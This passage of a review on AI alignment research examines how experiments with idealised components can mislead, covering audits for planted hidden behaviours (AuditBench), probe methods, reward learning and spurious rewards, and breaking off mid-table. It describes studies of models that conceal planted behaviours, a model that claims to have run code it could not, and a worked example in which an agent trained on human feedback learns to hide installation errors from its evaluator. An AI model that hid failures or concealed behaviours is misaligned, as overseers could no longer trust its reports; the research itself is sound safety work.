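Researchers could separate the three explanations by supplying more and more of what the agent has to work out.

| What the agent receives | What it no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| All the output from a thorough, fixed run of a tool | Decide when and how to use the tool |
| Only the output that bears on the planted behaviour | Pick out the evidence from the noise |
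| That output and a list of candidate behaviours | Think of the right hypothesis |

Suppose the agent scores 35% with the tool alone, 38% with the full output, 60% with only the relevant output and 90% with the list. Noise would then be a much bigger problem than under-use, and difficulty forming hypotheses would be a bigger one still. If the relevant output also gave only 38%, better filtering wouldn't help unless the agent became better at interpreting what it read.

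The single-prompt test comes closest to supplying the full output, but it adds a difficulty because the model making the guesses could not go back and question the target. A cleaner version would give the investigator the same output at the start and then let it investigate as usual.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not run the version with only relevant output, although their judge had already marked which output was strong evidence. This substitution would need care because the selection itself hints at the hidden behaviour. If every feature shown to the agent concerns government policy, the agent can guess the theme without understanding any single feature, and no real filter could select so well without being given the answer. Adding output that seems to support several behaviours the model does not have would make the test fairer.

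Giving the agent a list of candidates has a similar problem. If it had ten guesses and a list of the 14 planted behaviours, it would succeed 71% of the time by picking at random. It should have only one guess, which would be right 7% of the time by chance. It should also receive the list only after its investigation has ended, since an agent that had the list from the start would know what to look for and would also gather better evidence.

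No one appears to have given AuditBench's investigator such a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a suitable setup, in which a separate agent receives one hypothesis, without the reasoning behind it, and tries to both confirm and disprove it. Giving that agent true and false descriptions of planted behaviours would measure how well it tests hypotheses it doesn't have to invent.

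Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, supply the hypothesis in another way. They briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of its weights, and see how readily it learns the behaviour. In one experiment, they took five models, each with a different planted behaviour, and trained them on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own behaviour almost as fully as when every weight could change, but not the other behaviours. The fifth, which tended to leave tasks unfinished, did not show this pattern.

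This suggests that checking a correct hypothesis can be fairly easy even when the behaviour is hard to trigger. In a related experiment, ten attempts to draw out the behaviours had failed to distinguish the same models from matching controls. But this method doesn't involve an investigator, so it can't show how much a list would help one.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead supplied better evidence. In *Introspection Adapters*, they used hundreds of models with known behaviours, none from AuditBench, to train a small addition to a model that makes it describe its own learned behaviour. With the addition, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their planted behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, and Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best one.

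A correct description was therefore available at least some of the time for 89% of the models, but the agent often failed to report it. The 89% is only a rough guide to how much the agent missed, because it includes models that gave the right description only rarely. The tool's lead is also uncertain, because AuditBench's own figure for its best earlier tool is now 58.0%.

### Whether the answer key is complete

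The planted behaviour is a reliable standard for checking an audit's findings only if the planting worked and added nothing else. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. They also made smaller versions from Qwen 3 14B, another open model. Kane and colleagues filtered these by how clearly they showed the behaviour and used seven.

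Training can also add unintended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts and found that 20.3% contained replies in which the model also invented the user's next message. Almost all came from models with the stronger concealment training, whose data had included users' messages as if they were the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that accurately reported this fault would have been marked wrong under the answer key. Llama's own quirks can cause the same scoring problem, and the team did not try to remove them.

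AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether one exists, and wrong guesses aren't penalised if one of its ten guesses is right. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor that could conclude there was no hidden behaviour did so only about half the time for a Llama model with nothing planted. Otherwise, it usually reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models. A real audit would need to find hidden behaviours at a high rate and raise far fewer false alarms of this kind.

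### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow extra training left clear signs in the internal activity of the 33 models it studied. A behaviour that developed gradually over a model's whole training might not leave such signs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore treats natural-looking internal activity as one goal when making models with planted behaviours. It also cites a finding that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

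In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in models trained on documents than in the others. Nobody knows which training method best resembles the way a future model might acquire an unwanted behaviour. A tool's average score over the four groups of models therefore depends on a mix that the researchers chose, and its results on each group are more useful.

Shenoy and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters if a planted behaviour is already in the model when they train their self-describing addition. For the two behaviours they tested, models gave correct descriptions in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour was added afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when it was already there. A tool that detects what recent training has changed may therefore work less well on behaviours that have been in the model all along.

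Researchers can also use natural behaviours that others have already found. Kane and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. An earlier large search for unusual prompts had revealed this behaviour, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for inventing code runs and 0% for each of the other two behaviours. The model may still have those two behaviours even though the search didn't find them, so this test is less certain than one with planted behaviours. It also leaves out behaviours that no method has found, which are the ones auditors are most likely to miss.

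## Proofs that assume perfect learning

Experimenters can replace a part with an ideal version only if they can build that version. They can plant a behaviour in a model or train an agent on a game's true score, but they can't collect unlimited human judgements or observe what someone would do in every possible situation. In a proof, researchers can assume an ideal version they couldn't build and work out what follows, as the theorem about debate does with optimal play.

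If a method fails even with perfect learning, more data or a better learning algorithm can't fix it while the assumptions hold, because they would only bring it closer to the ideal case in which it fails. A proof also avoids the doubt left by the captioning study, whose supposedly perfect parts contained mistakes.

### Knowing everything a person does

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from how they act. Most versions assume that people act rationally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so it would be useful to learn their goals and their irrationality together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

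They idealise the learning completely. The observer already knows the person's *policy*, meaning the action the person would take in every situation, and also knows how the world responds to each action. More observation would add nothing. The observer only has to split the policy π into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions, well or badly. A pair fits the behaviour if

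p(R) = π

Every possible reward function is consistent with π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

As a small invented example, take a woman who always eats salad on Mondays and cake on Fridays.

| Explanation | Monday rewards (salad, cake) | Friday rewards (salad, cake) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy but weak-willed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward, except on Fridays |
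| Habit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a routine |
| Perfectly rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower reward |
| Opposite of the first | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward, except on Fridays |

All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. A machine designed to help her would serve salad every day under the first explanation and cake every day under the last. Asking her wouldn't show which is right, because her answer is another action that all five can explain. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

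### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They show that the habitual, perfectly rational and perfectly irrational explanations are always among the simplest.

One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns any pair that fits into the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of these three explanations. If the shortest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits and the instructions add 50, each of the three explanations takes at most 10,050 bits.

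A realistic account of someone's weaknesses is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as an argument and a conjecture, not a proof.

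But part of their result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

The result does depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single digit. But they would already have to know the sensible explanation to design it. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

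### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People often agree about one another's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human comparisons assumes that people usually prefer the clip with more reward and otherwise err at random, which rules out the perfectly irrational explanation. This assumption is plausible when someone compares two short clips of a simulated robot, but it works less well for systematic mistakes. Applied to the woman's meals, the formula would treat every Friday cake as evidence that she wants cake on Fridays.

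One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards beat almost anything her opponent Bob could hold. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers.

These goals are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning could tell them apart, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But they would first need to know which part of her reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob, and a brain doesn't label its parts.

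### A loss that any property can minimise

Researchers can record all of a language model's activations, but they don't know which pattern represents what the model takes to be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find that pattern without labels.

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions and makes two versions of each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and the researchers adjust the activations so that they don't simply reveal which word came last. They then train a probe p to give each version a probability of being true. If x<sup>+</sup> is the version ending in "yes" and x<sup>−</sup> the version ending in "no", the training minimises the sum over all questions of

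[p(x<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − p(x<sup>−</sup>))]² + [min(p(x<sup>+</sup>), p(x<sup>−</sup>))]²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The hope was that few patterns other than the model's knowledge would make both terms small.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can satisfy both terms perfectly. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, then setting p(x<sup>+</sup>) = h and p(x<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − h makes both terms zero for every question.

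| Question | Truth probe (yes, no) | Animal probe (yes, no) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are dogs reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The animal probe gets two of the three answers wrong, but its loss is still as low as possible. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on each question.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Wherever a probe gives an unwanted answer, the proof replaces each of its two probabilities with 1 minus that probability. For example, 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The first term of the loss is 0.01 before and after. To keep the second term the same, Farquhar and colleagues correct the loss so that it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, since the original favoured low ones for no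 good reason. So for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss as the original probe.

These theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to compute some of these properties from the activations, and training may not find the ones it can. A low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth, but CCS could still work if truth happened to be the easiest pattern to find.

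### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The team compared CCS with two standard methods that also use no labels. One finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorts the activations into two clusters. All three methods did well on ordinary reviews.

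The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The two standard methods sorted the texts by the added word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

A more realistic change had a similar effect. When each text included the opinion of a character called Alice, again positive or negative at random, all three methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The team can't be sure that the probes represented Alice's beliefs, since they may only have detected whether two words in the text matched.

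In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes had to classify each text before she answered. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly stayed accurate.

The experiments also used a classifier trained on the correct answers as a ceiling and a probe with random weights as a floor. The classifier worked well throughout, but the ceiling may be too high because Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same examples it was trained on. Their plots still support the idea that the information was in the activations. With the added words, positive and negative reviews still formed visible groups, though less prominent than those for "Banana" and "Shed".

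The added words had less effect on an instruction-tuned version of T5, a smaller model. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes clearly tracked it.

### Picking out the model's own beliefs

CCS would work if the model's knowledge were always the most prominent pattern left after the adjustment. This was roughly true for the ordinary reviews, but adding words to them was enough to make it false, and nobody can check whether it is true without labels.

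One proposed improvement is to require more kinds of consistency. For example, if a probe accepts two statements, it should also accept a statement that combines them. This would eliminate "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. Language models have to predict text by people with many different views, so they probably represent what those people believe. A political group's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own.

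A second reply is that several patterns will look like knowledge, but few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because models would benefit from representing the beliefs of many cultures, political groups and famous people. Even a short list might be hard to check. A pattern for "what a well-informed person would say" matches the model's own knowledge on every question that well-informed people get right. The two differ only on questions where such people are wrong or don't know the answer, and nobody can provide trustworthy labels for those questions.

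Researchers can avoid depending on human knowledge by planting the truth, as they did to train introspection adapters. But they must then also assume that a tool trained on planted truths works on natural ones, and the results with those adapters give some reason to doubt this.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Human labels raise a different problem when people can't see everything a system does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this by idealising almost everything about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The evaluator gives unlimited comparisons and usually prefers whichever outcome seems better, erring only at random. The learning algorithm fits those comparisons exactly, then finds the best possible behaviour for the learned reward. The one remaining flaw is that the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and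 has to guess what happened.

Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing observation o. The evaluator then rates the observation at

Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where the sum runs over all courses of events. When the same events always produce the same observation, standard training with unlimited data learns these apparent values, up to a constant, in place of the true ones.

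In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program, CUDA. The attempt may fail, and the agent can add a command that hides any error message. If only the driver appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

In one version of the example, the outcome is worth 11 if both installations succeed, −4 if the second fails openly, −5 if it fails and the agent hides this, and 1 if the agent stops after installing the driver. The second installation succeeds half the time when attempted. The evaluator thinks a log that mentions only the driver is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a deliberate stop, so the evaluator values that log at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2.

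| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors is worse than reporting them but looks better to the evaluator, so training produces an agent that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its performance. More comparisons would only measure the 4.5 more precisely.

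Only an evaluator who thought a hidden failure more than 83% likely would prevent this, and that much suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%. Stopping after the driver is now the best choice, with a true value of 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, since the agent makes a worse choice to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

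They prove that whenever this kind of training leads away from the truly best behaviour, the result involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Real evaluators do misjudge what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to have grasped it.

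### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Letting the evaluator see everything would remove the problem. Under the other assumptions, full observation and unlimited comparisons reveal the true values up to a constant, which is enough to find the best behaviour. In the CUDA example, listing the agent's commands in the log might be enough. Full observation is much less practical when an agent takes thousands of actions and nobody has time to read them all.

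The problem would also disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves. An evaluator who knew that the agent hides every error would recognise a log that shows only the driver as a failure. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because someone with that knowledge could work out the agent's average performance without looking at the log.

Their main proposal is to keep the evaluator's view limited but give the learning algorithm the evaluator's beliefs after each observation. The algorithm can then search for true values that would explain the evaluator's comparisons. This sometimes identifies the values uniquely, but it can also leave an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove.

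The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the evaluator thinks the cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 in both fits the comparisons, but so does a reward of 30 when the agent was set to hide errors and −10 when it was not. An algorithm that learned the second pair would again train the agent to hide errors.

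Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulated settings. Standard training never found the best behaviour, but training with the correct beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The same ambiguity affected one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

In practice, researchers cannot specify an evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe the evaluator as thinking in terms of a few features, such as "the program works" or "the agent hid an error". They assume that the researchers know these features, how strongly each is actually present in any course of events, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after each observation. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features' rewards, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator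 believes that feature is present.

For instance, an evaluator might rate one log at 10, believing with strength 1 that the program works and with strength 0 that there is a hidden error, and rate another log at 2, believing each with strength 0.5. A working program must then be worth 10 and a hidden error −6, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. The learner can infer both rewards even though the evaluator was never certain that an error was hidden. If the evaluator had held the second set of beliefs about every log, the learner could infer only that the two rewards add up to 4.

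Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be determined from the ratings if weighted sums of the believed strengths can reproduce the actual strengths in every possible course of events. They call such a model of the evaluator complete. This condition is easier to meet when evaluators see a wide variety of cases, but using it requires knowing the evaluator's features and beliefs.

Lang and Forré relax this requirement too. A model of the evaluator doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and is itself complete. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, assuming that a linear formula can translate these into human features. The success of linear probes on chess and Othello is mildly encouraging, but those probes needed labels, and an evaluator's beliefs are much harder to label than a chess position. Lang and Forré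 call their proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

### What a proof leaves open

The impossibility results of Armstrong and Mindermann and of Farquhar and colleagues show that perfect data or a perfect loss can leave wrong answers available, but not how often a real algorithm would choose one. Farquhar and colleagues needed experiments to show that CCS does choose them. The first theorem by Lang and colleagues is stronger, because in their setting perfect training can select the wrong behaviour.

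Experiments can reveal this kind of ambiguity without a proof, as CoinRun did when reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. But the CoinRun agents might conceivably have done better with more training on the same levels. A proof that two goals fit all possible data of a given kind removes that doubt for that kind of data. The proof no longer applies if the levels change or if the method assumes that some goals are more likely than others.

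Lang and colleagues also checked their theory by training agents. In the CUDA example, the agents switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly where the theory predicted. In a similar example about installing the Python package NumPy, the results differed from the prediction in four settings. But the evaluator was a program with the beliefs that the theory assumes, so the agreement supports the calculations but provides little evidence about how real people interpret a log.

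A proof that a method works with unlimited data doesn't show how much data is enough, or whether a real network will learn the right reward from it. In the ideal case, an evaluator who sees everything provides enough information to find the best behaviour. But on two of the Atari games, training with a judge that never erred did not match training on the true score.

Some proofs cover cases close to the ideal. Lang and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's beliefs leave no ambiguity, a small error ρ in the assumed beliefs changes the inferred values by at most a fraction ρQ of their overall size. Q depends on the situation and can become very large when the beliefs nearly leave an ambiguity. With ρ = 0.01, Q = 5 would limit the error to 5%, while Q = 500 would allow an error five times as large as the values.

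## When the ideal part gives no upper bound

The argument for concept failure assumes that no part anyone could build would score higher than the ideal one. If that is wrong, a method can miss its target with ideal parts even though the idea behind it is sound. The assumption has already failed in cases where corrected activity lists made captions worse and where learned rewards led to better results than true ones. An ideal part can also make a method look better than it is, either because the part supplies the answer or because researchers credit it with gains that a useless part would also have produced.

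### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on how much the scores differ. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score above average more likely. If all the outputs a model is likely to produce get nearly the same score, training hardly changes the model, even when the reward model ranks those outputs correctly.

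They measure how far apart the scores are by the *reward variance*:

Σ π(y) [R(y) − R̄]²

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces output y, R(y) is the output's score, and R̄ is the average score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

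A second theorem covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each output. For any starting point, some perfectly accurate reward models make progress arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate ones make it fast.

An invented example with three outputs shows how this happens. A model answers a customer rudely half the time, blandly 49% of the time and excellently 1% of the time. In the simplified setting, the true reward G at first rises at the rate

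Σ π(y)² [G(y) − Ḡ] [R(y) − R̄]

| | True reward | Accurate reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude answer (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bland answer (49%) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Excellent answer (1%) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.249 |
| Initial rise in true reward | 0.044 | 0.0016 | 0.074 |

The accurate reward model gives nearly the same score to the rude and bland answers, which make up 99% of what the model being trained writes. It scores only the excellent answer much higher, and the model hardly ever produces that answer. Training on the flawed reward model is at first about 46 times as fast as training on the accurate one, and faster even than training on the true reward. But with enough training, the flawed reward model leads to a bland answer every time and a true reward of 0.6, while the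 accurate one eventually leads to the excellent answer and a true reward of 1.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They treated a strong existing reward model's scores as the truth and trained five weaker reward models to imitate its preferences, each on a different mixture of data. They also made a reward model that was perfectly accurate but slow to train with, by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. Because multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, they put all the rewards on the same scale first.

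| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, from the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, from half own and half other outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, from other outputs only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model also worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the model being trained exploited their mistakes.

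Across the six reward models other than the true reward, variance correlated strongly with the rise in true reward after one pass (0.83), but accuracy on the model's own outputs did not (−0.28). The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best (0.94). Six models is a small sample, and one was built to be accurate and slow, which makes accuracy look less useful than it normally is.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a ceiling measured with one language model may not hold for another.

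Researchers who had tried only the squeezed reward and stopped after two passes might have concluded that the method fails even with perfect judgements. To avoid this mistake, they can try several ideal versions of the part, such as rewards with the same ranking but different gaps between scores, and keep training until the results level off. If a flawed part wins early and a perfect one wins later, the early score measures how fast the method learns and is little evidence of how well it can eventually perform.

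Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several outputs and the reward model picks one, offers another check. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method, because only the ranking of the outputs matters. If a perfect ranking improves the chosen outputs but training on the same reward achieves little, the training process is probably what limits the results.

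### A label that tells the model when to stop

In *self-correction*, a language model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again using that review. Several early papers reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments used the true answer to decide when to stop, so a model that was already right had no chance to change its answer.

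They repeated the experiments with and without the labels, allowing up to two rounds of correction. GSM8K contains school math problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions, and HotpotQA has factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

| Model and test | First answer | Correction with true labels | Correction without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
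| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Removing the labels turned every gain into a loss. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, but when it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of only 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance.

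The labels help even a system that can't reason. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question. A program could keep GPT-3.5's right answers and replace each wrong one with a random guess among the options not yet rejected. Two rounds of guessing would correct half of the wrong answers and raise the score to 87.9%. This gain of 12.1 points is close to the 13.9 that GPT-3.5 gained with labels, so GPT-3.5's reviews may have contributed very little.

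Whether using the label counts as leakage depends on the type of question. A perfect reviewer could check an answer on GSM8K by reworking the school mathematics problem, so the label stands in for a check that a real part might one day perform. The 84.3% is then a valid upper bound for a model with a perfect reviewer, but it was a mistake to report it as the score of a working method. On HotpotQA the label does leak, because a model that has never learned a fact can't find its error by rereading its answer. The 59.0% is therefore higher than perfect reviewing could achieve with the facts GPT-4 had learned.

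Researchers can fix this by restricting the oracle to what a perfect version of the real part could know. For self-correction, they could have a skilled person read the question and the model's written reasoning, without the answer key or any reference works, and report only the errors visible there. The model would then get credit for fixing an arithmetic error, but it would get no hint that a date it recalled was wrong.

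These numbers come from 2023 models, and later papers disagree. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claims the opposite in its title, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still describes a "blind spot". Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to recognise wrong solutions, which suggests that training on true labels can supply some of the missing judgement, but Huang and colleagues studied what a model could do with prompting alone.

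### Random rewards that raise the score

A correct upper bound can still mislead if nobody knows how well the method does with a useless part. Developers often train language models on mathematics by rewarding every answer that a program marks correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with progressively worse ones, ending with rewards decided by a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, of which it solved 49.4% before this training.

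| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In the terms used for other methods, the coin toss gives a floor of 70.8% and the correct rewards give a ceiling of 78.5%, so only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain depend on the rewards being right. Rewarding the most common answer seems to achieve 93% of the possible gain when measured from the untrained model, but it closes only 74% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

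Other model families responded differently.

| Family | Correct rewards | Wrong answers rewarded | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain, but slower in the smaller model |
| Qwen2.5, general-purpose | Clear gain | Clear gain | Less reliable |
| Llama 3 | Smaller gain | Little gain or a loss | Little gain or a loss |
| OLMo 2 | Clear gain | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |

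A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore credit it with gains that a random reward would also have produced. Shao and colleagues found that two recently proposed training methods worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the other models.

### Where the gains came from

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Before training on random rewards, 65% of its answers contained code, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training, as many as 95.6% of its answers contained code.

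If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also tested the habit by making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, which had no such useful habit.

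The reason random rewards would strengthen a habit is less clear. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so random rewards should push the model in no particular direction over time. But the algorithm also clips its updates, which limits how far each one can change the model's probabilities. Shao and colleagues calculate that clipping stops the random pushes from cancelling out, leaving a net push towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but present clipping as the explanation in their revised version of February 2026.

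*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause and points instead to the model's starting accuracy, according to Mao, Yu and colleagues in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). A model that starts out more accurate writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer of them get rewarded by chance.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, and that later training helped it recall the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a school mathematics competition, also fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards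 added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The starting score may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised test results. Most of the papers had reported starting scores well below those results, and some trained models scored lower than the original model had when it was tested properly. Such a gain could come from learning the test's answer format, and a better prompt would also fix the format. Huang and colleagues had found the same fault in a paper on self-correction. With that paper's prompts, self-correction raised the score on a writing task from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction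 and 75.1% after it.

### How to measure a floor

Mao and colleagues have since shown that memorised test answers can't be the whole explanation. They tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at many points in its training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards did little for the early versions but sometimes produced large gains in later ones.

They also gave two of these versions the same written answers and random rewards. The later version, saved soon after its developers switched to more selective training data, gained more on average.

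| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
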